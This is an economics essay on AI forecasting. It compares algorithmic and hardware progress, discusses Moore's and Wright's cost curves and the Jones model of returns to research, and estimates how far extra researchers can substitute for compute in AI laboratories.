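The economist Robin Hanson found it strange that algorithms and computer hardware improve at similar rates. Huge companies with expensive factories make the chips, while many algorithms come from individuals and small groups who watch and copy one another. Hanson suspected a common cause and thought it was most likely hardware.

The similarity between algorithmic and hardware progress is less striking now than when he wrote. The algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied improved at very different rates, and nearly half did not improve at all. People mostly compare algorithms with hardware in fields where both have done well, so the similarity is partly a selection effect. It still needs some explanation in chess, Go and SAT solving, where both contributed a lot for decades.

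Perhaps the good ideas had little to do with hardware and the rates matched by chance. The time-leap experiments give this some support, because new solvers and chess programs beat the old ones even on slow machines. But researchers may have needed fast machines to find ideas that also work on slow ones. The Stockfish team, for example, tests each new version by playing it against earlier ones, and faster computers let it test more changes.

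Faster hardware can also make a known algorithm worth using, and this alone can produce similar rates of progress in algorithms and hardware. Suppose that users of the two sorting methods always sort the longest list their computers can handle in a fixed time. At first they sort a million items with the better method, which takes 50,000 times fewer steps than the simple one. Computers then become 1,000 times faster. Users can now sort about 680 million items, and the better method takes about 23 million times fewer steps, so its advantage has grown about 460-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress has been 89 per cent as large as hardware progress, well inside Grace's range, even though nobody invented a new algorithm. This idealised case works only where problems grow along with computers.

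If Hanson's explanation is right, progress in algorithms that run step by step should also have slowed, because chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one thing after another, though they were still getting better at doing many things at once. The SAT results fit this. Among solvers that run step by step, all tested on the 2019 computer, the best from 2003 or 2004 solved 93 problems, one from 2008 solved 178, and the best from 2019 solved 195. But this is weak support, because there were only 200 problems, which left solvers after 2008 little room to improve.

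Both kinds of progress may instead follow demand. When a task becomes valuable, companies buy faster computers for it and programmers work harder on the software. Low demand may explain why some of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families never improved, since few people may have worked on them. Demand explains progress in Go less well, because Go programs improved by about a stone a year for three decades with no sign of an industry behind them. Individuals, pairs of programmers and university teams wrote most of these programs.

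Hardware is the strongest candidate for at least part of the common cause, because the sorting arithmetic holds for any algorithm with the same growth in steps. We can't tell from the evidence how much effort mattered. Grace found that even for a chess program with a single author, nobody knew how many hours the author had spent or how many ideas came from other people. Without counts of people or hours, a field where growing effort kept progress steady looks the same as one where effort made no difference.

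### Who keeps the chips improving?

If hardware drives algorithms, it matters what drives hardware. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that rate has taken more researchers over time, although it held for so long that many people treat it as automatic. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that achieving the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

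Their method splits growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Chip density doubled every two years, a steady continuous growth rate of 35 per cent a year. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to growth must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8 per cent a year according to the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and that it fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

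If the chip industry suddenly went back to its staffing of the early 1970s, the formula implies that growth would drop to 35/18, or about 2 per cent a year, and density would double every 36 years instead of every two. If staffing had never risen, density would probably be growing faster than that now, because the industry would have made fewer discoveries and would have more of the easy ones left. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because effort rose so fast. The formal model of diminishing returns describes how quickly discoveries get harder.

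Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises transistor density by a fixed percentage, so by their measure a researcher who adds the same number of transistors every year becomes less productive. They say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This is the right question for forecasting, since forecasts of computing power assume exponential growth.

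Moore's law therefore depended on continued hiring by the chip industry, but not on the chess programmers who benefited from it. AI developers are somewhere in between, because their orders help pay for chip research. Training compute has recently grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, and Moore's law, a doubling every two years, accounts for only about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from bigger budgets, longer training runs and better chip designs, all of which depend on decisions that people in the AI and chip industries could have made differently.

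### Falling costs: time or experience?

Economists have argued about the same issue in manufacturing for much longer. Two simple formulas describe how the cost of a product falls:

Moore: cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = c₁ × Z^(−b),

where t is time, Z is the total number of units ever made, and m and b measure how fast the cost falls. Theodore Wright proposed the second formula in 1936 for aircraft. As *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) explains, economists can read Moore's formula as exogenous innovation and Wright's as endogenous, meaning that it results from what producers do. If a factory closes, Moore's formula has the cost of its product falling anyway, while Wright's has it staying where it is.

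It is rarely possible to tell from past data whether Wright's or Moore's formula is right. Suppose that total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Wright's formula fits perfectly, but so does Moore's, with a fall of about 11 per cent a year. Their predictions differ only if the growth of output speeds up or slows down. If a government placed enough orders to double total output every year, costs would fall by 20 per cent a year under Wright's formula and by 11 per cent under Moore's. A study of 62 products by Nagy and others found that both formulas beat several alternatives and that Wright's did marginally better than Moore's.

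Ups and downs in production are of limited help because total output to date smooths them out. In a series of American aircraft contracts from the 1940s, monthly growth in production varied by about 4.7 percentage points, while growth in total output varied by about 0.6 points. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two formulas give similar forecasts when total output grows this steadily. The same problem applies to compute and staff in AI.

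Falling costs can also raise output, because a cheaper product sells more. The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly this can mislead. Suppose that cost falls by 5 per cent a year regardless of experience. Sales grow by 5 per cent a year on their own and by another 5 per cent because of the lower price. Costs then fall half as fast as total output grows, so an economist who knew only costs and output would estimate b at 0.5. This would imply that each doubling of output cuts the cost by 29 per cent, even though output has no effect on cost.

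### American production in the Second World War

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American production in World War II because it came close to a case where demand didn't depend on price and output didn't grow smoothly. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a review board wrote in 1943 that the test was victory, not low cost. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders for particular weapons rose and fell as strategy changed.

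Lafond and colleagues put both influences into one equation:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at),

where b is the effect of experience and a is the effect of time. If a product whose output surged got cheaper much faster than one whose output barely grew over the same months, experience must have mattered. If both got cheaper at the same rate, time is enough to explain it.

Lafond and colleagues used three datasets, partly from government and company archives. The first covers labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, and the third has ten indices of contract prices. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why wartime data are useful. Production started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours needed for each car kept falling. That counts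 against the idea that costs depend on a factory's current rate of production. The M-20 example can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, because both kept increasing, so they also needed to compare many products.

Experience and the time trend each explained about half of the average fall in costs, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports roughly the same split. So if costs had been falling by 10 per cent a year, doubling the growth of total output would have raised the annual fall to about 15 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if Wright's formula explained the whole fall and 10 per cent if Moore's did.

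This is better evidence than an ordinary cost curve, but the even split is only an average, and the effect of experience varied a great deal between products. The data also don't show what experience consists of. It could be workers learning their jobs, or research that a company does more of when it produces more. Lafond and colleagues describe earlier work on Liberty ships that attributed most of a gain to new equipment, where others had credited learning. Factories had limited reason to cut costs under wartime contracts, so experience might have a larger effect in a competitive market.

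The half that Lafond and colleagues call exogenous is exogenous only to each product, so it includes whatever made all the products cheaper together, such as techniques that spread between factories. The war effort as a whole may have caused some of that, in which case total demand mattered more than the even split suggests.

### Which comparisons hold for AI

Comparing AI's software progress with its growth in training compute is a misleading way to check it against Grace's range, because Grace compared algorithms with better machines, whereas training compute also grew because companies spent more. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, a 3-fold yearly gain in software efficiency is 73 per cent as large, measured in logarithms, which is inside her range of 50 to 100 per cent. A 10-fold gain would be 153 per cent as large, which is outside it. Against chips that double in density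 every two years, even a 3-fold yearly gain in software is about three times as large as the hardware gain. Either AI software has improved unusually fast by the standards of the older fields, or its gains include things, such as better training data, that have no equivalent in a chess program or a SAT solver.

The effect of scale carries over better to AI. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute for much the same reason that a better sorting method saves more time on a longer list. But chess shows that some software gains barely depend on scale.

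A reader of Christiano's chess post objected that chess is far from a typical problem in AI, and that a field with a long record must have progressed unusually slowly, or someone would have finished it. This is a fair reason to distrust the rate of progress in chess as a guide to AI, but a weaker reason to avoid using chess to study how hardware and software combine.

The older fields provide the least evidence about the effect of research labour. One person could write a leading chess program, as Robert Houdart did with Houdini, and test changes on ordinary computers. Tests at the frontier of AI are far more expensive, so adding people without adding chips could achieve much less there. Semiconductors are a closer comparison because chip researchers also need costly equipment. The semiconductor record is good evidence that steady exponential progress can depend on ever more researchers,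 but Bloom and colleagues counted the researchers without estimating to what extent additional equipment could have replaced them.

Wright's formula is the hardest to apply to AI. An aircraft manufacturer learns by building its thousandth aircraft, but an AI developer can copy a finished model almost for free and learns little from doing so. The nearest equivalent to total output is probably the total amount of research, including experiments. Demand for research has always depended on results, unlike wartime orders, which did not depend on cost.

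## How much more progress does more research effort buy?

Past growth rates rarely show what extra effort would have achieved, so forecasters combine them with a model of how research produces improvements. The usual model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on productivity growth in whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways of fitting this model to data and applies it to several kinds of software.

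### Duplicated work and harder ideas

In the Jones model, software efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β),

where A is software efficiency, R is research effort, t is time and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. In practice, two teams may work on the same idea, so λ is probably below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and a laboratory needs four times the effort to progress twice as fast.

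The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects the next improvement. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that yearly percentage halves each time efficiency doubles. When β is above 0, economists say that ideas are getting harder to find.

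Estimates of both exponents for whole economies vary widely. Those listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) include values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort, and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing knowledge (1 − β here). A knowledge exponent above 1 would mean ideas are getting easier to find.

### Combining the exponents into r

Suppose a laboratory whose efficiency has been growing steadily doubles its effort and keeps it at twice the level it would otherwise have had. Growth immediately speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. Efficiency then climbs above its old path, which makes further improvements harder to find, and growth slows again. It returns to its old rate when the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra effort. If efficiency is by then m times what it would have been,

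2^λ × m^(−β) = 1, so m = 2^(λ/β).

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Permanently doubling research effort therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^r in the long run, but it raises the growth rate only temporarily.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut for estimating r. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, R^λ × A^(−β) must be constant too, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

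r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

These are continuous growth rates, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues apply the shortcut to AI by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

### What happens if effort stops growing

If r and λ are both 1, then β is also 1 and the model reduces to dA/dt = θ × R, so a fixed amount of effort adds a fixed amount of efficiency each year. Suppose effort has been tripling every year for a long time, and efficiency is 1 today and growing at a rate of 1.10. Then θ × R is 1.10, and if effort stays at today's level, efficiency will rise by 1.10 every year.

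| Years from now | Efficiency if effort freezes | Growth over the previous year | Efficiency if effort keeps tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 110% | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 52% | 9 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 34% | 27 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10% | 59,049 |

If research effort is frozen at today's level, progress slows sharply but doesn't stop. It holds up fairly well at first because effort had been growing so fast that all past research equals only about eleven months (1/1.10 years) of work at today's pace. Three more years at that pace add 3.3 times as much research as had been done before, so efficiency ends up 4.3 times as high.

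Extra effort works the same way in reverse. If the laboratory doubled its effort today and then kept tripling it each year, efficiency after three years would be 1 + 2 × 26 = 53 instead of 27. Reaching 53 at the normal pace would take about seven months longer.

The result of a freeze also depends on λ, which the shortcut can't reveal. Under the same assumptions but with any λ, efficiency t years after a freeze is

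A = (1 + λ × g × t)^(r/λ),

where g is the growth rate of effort before the freeze. With r still at 1 and effort having tripled yearly, three years of frozen effort give these results:

| λ | β | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 27 |

Before the freeze, all four rows have the same history, with effort and efficiency both tripling every year. In the last row, effort barely affects efficiency, which follows a nearly exogenous trend. A forecaster who knows only that r is 1 therefore can't say whether a hiring freeze would prevent most of the expected progress or hardly any.

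### When the shortcut fails

The shortcut works only if growth is steady. In the frozen case, efficiency rises 4.3-fold while effort doesn't grow at all, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives an infinite r when the true value is 1. The shortcut also overstates r, though by less, whenever effort has been growing too slowly to sustain the current pace of progress. If effort has only just started to grow faster, the shortcut understates r.

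Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, measuring effort by the number of tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. Fitting the full model gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, about a third of the shortcut's figure. If r is 0.83, 23 per cent more testing each year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run, far below the 55 per cent observed.

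Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut is reasonably accurate when effort rises steadily and λ is high. It is less reliable when λ is low, because growth then takes longer to settle after a change in effort. AI may not meet these conditions now. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The assumption that effort triples each year fits the period before that change better than the period after it.

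### Estimates from software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people who had published papers on each subject. The table lists these fields alongside chess. The growth in authors is calculated from the rate of improvement and the shortcut estimate.

| Field | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effort per year | r by the shortcut | r from the full model | 90% interval |
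|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% | 23% (tests) | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 152% | 89% (authors) | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 113% | 58% (authors) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 41% | 9% (authors) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 12% | 8% (authors) | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess interval comes from a standard error of 0.15. For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was centred on 1 and ran from 0.03 to 37.5, and they had only one observation per field to narrow it. They also set up the calculation so that steady growth was the typical case. This helps explain why most of the results are close to the shortcut, and it means the agreement between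 those two columns is not independent confirmation.

The high figure for SAT solvers is based on particularly little data. Nobody had measured the assumed doubling of their efficiency every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling for chips and from Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a program needs, which isn't the same as how much computation it needs.

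Computer chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests. The data provide some evidence that effort matters. A statistical test rejected a λ of zero (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first four fifths of the data, with and without effort. The version with effort assigned the remaining fifth about 16 times the probability that the other version did, which they consider only a slight advantage. A single neural-network method had a large effect on the record, causing a sudden jump in 2020.

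The evidence for the American economy is weaker still. Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32, assuming that λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data but couldn't rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Research effort and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would.

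Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives chess more weight than the other fields because of the data available for it. Chess may still be a poor guide to the value of AI researchers. A chess test combines a developer's idea with machine time, so an r of 0.83 describes the return to more testing. The return to hiring more programmers might be higher or lower.

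Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the same estimates and reaches a higher estimate for AI. It also gives a rough r of 4 for algorithms in general, dividing the median improvement that Sherry and Thompson found, 28 per cent a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, 7 per cent a year. But that median is for problems with a billion items. Their medians would give an r of about 2 for a million items and just under 1 for a thousand.

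Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pre-training, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 for when the supply of chips stops growing. Both adjustments are informal judgements, and doubling an estimate twice can raise almost any value in the table above 1.

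### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

The value 1 matters most if AI systems take over all the research. Effort would then be proportional to the efficiency of those systems multiplied by the chips available to run them. With the chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

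times as long as the last one. At an r of 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and progress fades. At an r of 3 each takes 63 per cent as long, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. While people do the research, nothing special happens at 1. An r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 have almost the same implications for hiring.

The estimates of r cluster near 1, although nothing in the Jones model makes that value likely. They do so partly because efficiency and effort tend to grow quickly in the same fields. Computer vision improved fast while its research community nearly doubled every year, whereas linear programming improved slowly while its community grew by 8 per cent a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort therefore gives a similar r for both fields. This might mean that research has similar returns everywhere, or that researchers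 move to fields where progress is fast.

The choice of which researchers to count can also move an estimate of r from one side of 1 to the other. Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers dealt with both computer vision and deep learning, a new group that grew from a small base. If the right group were instead all computer vision researchers, and their number grew by 20 per cent a year (an invented figure), the shortcut would give an r of about 5 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues say they had no principled way to choose, because one growth rate per field is too little data to test one count against another.

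Given these problems, the intervals in the table understate the uncertainty about AI. They depend on the model being right and on the number of researchers being the correct measure of effort. The evidence makes an r of 0.1 or 20 implausible for software, but it isn't enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

### If software improves tenfold a year

The estimate of r = 1 for AI combines the 2024 finding by Ho and colleagues that software improves threefold a year with a threefold yearly rise in effort. The effort figure is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year, that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff are weighted by one third and chips by two thirds, effort grows 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year.

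The software figure is much less certain, as Ho's later estimate of 10-fold a year shows. The table gives the r that the shortcut implies for different combinations.

| Software progress per year | Effort doubles yearly | Effort triples yearly | Effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

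Replacing 3 with 10 raises r from 1 to 2.1. If λ is 1, three years of frozen effort would then yield a 21-fold gain instead of 4.3-fold, and three years of continued tripling of effort would yield a 1,000-fold gain instead of 27-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the freeze removes about 56 per cent of the progress in both cases.

A higher r doesn't put a laboratory further ahead in time either. Permanently doubling effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2 if r is 1 and by 4.3 if r is 2.1. If effort triples every year, efficiency grows 3-fold a year in the first case and 10-fold in the second, so both gains equal 7.6 months of ordinary progress, the time effort takes to double. To estimate how far ahead extra effort puts a laboratory, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effort more than the disputed rate of software progress.

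The 10-fold estimate includes gains from better data, so the measure of effort must also include data contractors. If effort measured this way quadrupled each year, r would be 1.7 rather than 2.1.

### High returns to labour in a field driven by chips

The studies above treat research effort as a single quantity. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, divide it into computing power and labour, using a standard form that economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

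research output = productivity × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people working in the field. Ten per cent more people would raise output by about 8 per cent, and ten per cent more computing power by about 2 per cent. Yet Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law has been the main driver of progress in AI.

The two claims are compatible because computing power grew much faster than the workforce. It doubled about every two years, a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year. That contributed 0.2 × 35, or 7 percentage points, to annual growth in output. This alone would double output every ten years, about as fast as the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents grew. The workforce would have had to grow by nearly 9 per cent a year, doubling every eight years, to contribute as much.

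Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents 0.8 and 0.2 from the American research and development services industry, where payroll makes up about 80 per cent of value added, rather than from data on AI progress. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they treated an input's share of spending as its elasticity. They attributed everything other than payroll to computing power, so they describe 0.2 as an upper limit on its exponent.

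The limit is probably wrong for today's AI laboratories, because that industry includes many firms that spend little on chips. If salaries are only about a third of a laboratory's research costs, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same reasoning gives labour an exponent of about 0.33. Ten per cent more researchers would then add about 3 per cent to output, not 8.

The formula fits the long-run growth of papers and patents fairly well, but this is a weak test. Douglas and Verstyuk adjusted only the starting level for each measure, which makes the test stricter, but many combinations of two rising series would follow a third about as closely. Papers and patents are also poor measures of capability. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, several times faster than the formula predicts.

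They suggest that AI's share of all computing power grew, though they had assumed it was constant. The sales of the chip company Nvidia equalled 3 per cent of American investment in computers in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did over those years, an exponent of 0.2 would alone double output every 2.5 years, close to the rate in the index. Changing the input this way makes the formula fit and attributes even more of the growth to chips, but they made the change after seeing the result.

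### What a count of researchers leaves out

A headcount counts a new graduate and a leading scientist equally, and it leaves out the experiments that researchers run. If compute for experiments grows faster than staff, total effort grows faster than the headcount, and an estimate of r based on people alone is too high. Suppose that experimental compute in computer vision grew fourfold a year and counted for half of research effort (both figures are invented). With authors growing by 89 per cent a year, effort would have grown about 2.7-fold a year, and r would be 0.9 instead of 1.45.

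Spending covers both people and machines, but a rush to hire raises salaries, so twice the budget buys less than twice the research. The last people hired may also be less productive than the first. An analyst can divide spending by a price index, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable one for AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year and wages don't.

These problems also affect older estimates. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they couldn't decide whose research to count. Other economists have argued that Bloom and colleagues' results for Moore's law would change if effort were measured in other reasonable ways. Erdil and colleagues think this criticism is stronger now that the chosen measure has turned out to have no clear statistical link to American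 productivity.

### Success attracts researchers

Progress attracts researchers and money, so an estimate of r may partly measure the strength of that attraction. As an extreme case, suppose software efficiency triples every year for reasons unrelated to staff. Revenue triples with it, and companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research, so effort triples too. The shortcut gives an r of 1 even though the extra researchers caused none of the progress.

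Data with more variation can help only if effort changes for reasons unconnected with how promising the research looks. If a run of easy discoveries attracts people to a field, effort will be high just when progress is fast, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If managers add people when progress stalls, the estimate will be too low. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the amount of chess testing without otherwise affecting chess programs, but found nothing. They accept that this problem could overturn their finding that effort mattered.

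Douglas and Verstyuk avoid part of the problem by taking their exponents from payroll data instead of fitting them to AI progress. They therefore have to assume that firms know what researchers and computers are worth.

### Training compute and the limits of r

The Jones model, as applied to software, leaves out training compute. It treats an efficiency gain as equally valuable on any amount of hardware, but the Transformer's gains depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory trains with more compute.

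If AI is even partly like this, an r estimated while training runs were growing would overstate what researchers could achieve once the runs stopped growing. Eth and Davidson suggest one reason is that each increase in computing power may have opened up new easy discoveries, so researchers never had to attempt many of the hard ones at any given scale. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the past link between hardware and software progress.

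A more optimistic explanation of the same record is that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they had. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because almost nobody at the frontier needed to look for them during the period the estimates cover.

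## Can more researchers make up for less computing power?

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire more researchers or use AI systems to do research. The extra labour can replace some experimental compute, because researchers with more time can design better experiments, drop weak ideas before testing them and stop failing runs early. But they still need compute to test the remaining ideas, and they need a lot of it if only tests on large models are informative.

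### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If a laboratory produces a fixed amount of research at the lowest cost, and wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, its compute per researcher will rise by σ per cent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a large increase in one achieves little without more of the other.

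The standard formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

research effort = [γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s]^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb–Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

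If compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, research effort is also 1. If σ is 2, s is 0.5, and multiplying labour by ten raises effort to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and the same increase in labour raises effort only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The last column of the table shows how many researchers the laboratory would need to keep its research effort unchanged if it lost half its compute.

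| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers | Researchers needed to offset half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | No number is enough |

The rows barely differ for small changes, so σ hardly matters to a laboratory deciding whether to hire ten per cent more people. It matters a great deal for a hundredfold increase, which AI systems working as researchers might one day provide. Duplicated work lowers all these gains. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers would make progress 2.1 times as fast when σ is 2 and 1.3 times as fast when σ is 0.5.

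### What laboratories spend

If a laboratory minimizes the cost of its research, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Epoch AI collected spending figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | Up to $2.9 billion | At least 59% |
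| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Anthropic's staff figure includes other costs that Epoch AI couldn't separate, and all three companies' figures probably include people who do no research. So labour's share of research costs is probably below 41 per cent at Anthropic and below about 25 to 28 per cent at the other two. If we take these percentages at face value, ten per cent more researchers would add between 2 and 4 per cent to research effort.

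The compute figures include final training runs, which accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI based this estimate on reports that the company had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of final training runs separately. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, or about $400 million at middle values. The accounting assumption hardly affects the result, since without it final runs would be about 12 per cent of the total instead of 10.

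These proportions can change quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

Spending shares are a good guide to marginal value only if managers can freely shift money between staff and chips, and often they can't. New staff take up their colleagues' time, which doesn't appear in the salary bill, and a company may buy chips partly to serve customers later. Cloud providers that invest in a laboratory may not charge it the market price for compute.

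Even accurate shares give no information about σ. At the starting point of the table above, compute's share would be 50 per cent in every row, but the rows differ in how that share changes when prices change. If chips get cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on compute when σ is below 1, and a larger share when σ is above 1.

Companies with little compute can stay close behind the leaders by copying them, so their success is weak evidence that researchers can substitute for compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on, and followers also learn from publications and rumours which ideas work. A company that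 copies needs fewer experiments whatever the value of σ.

### Wages and chip prices at four laboratories

The only direct estimate of σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of inputs between 2014 and 2024. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

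ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p),

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. They fitted this line to 27 yearly observations, allowing each company its own constant, and took the slope as σ.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are strong substitutes. Allowing for uncertainty in the data roughly doubles the standard error.

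The baseline model treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. Whitfill and Wu thought this might be wrong, because a laboratory with bigger models may need bigger experiments. In an alternative model they replaced compute with the number of experiments it could pay for near the scale of the largest models:

E = x × K / T,

where T is the compute used for training frontier models. The factor x allows for tests on smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is good enough, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, its size doesn't affect σ.

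This model gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and frontier experiments are only useful in fixed proportions, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments achieves nothing.

The same history can support both answers. In an invented example, wages stay flat over some period, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its starting level, training runs and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and staff grow 2.6-fold.

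| | Compute as the input | Frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls to 1/10 | Rises 100-fold (1,000 × 1/10) |
| Units per researcher | Rise about 380-fold | Fall to 1/2.6 |
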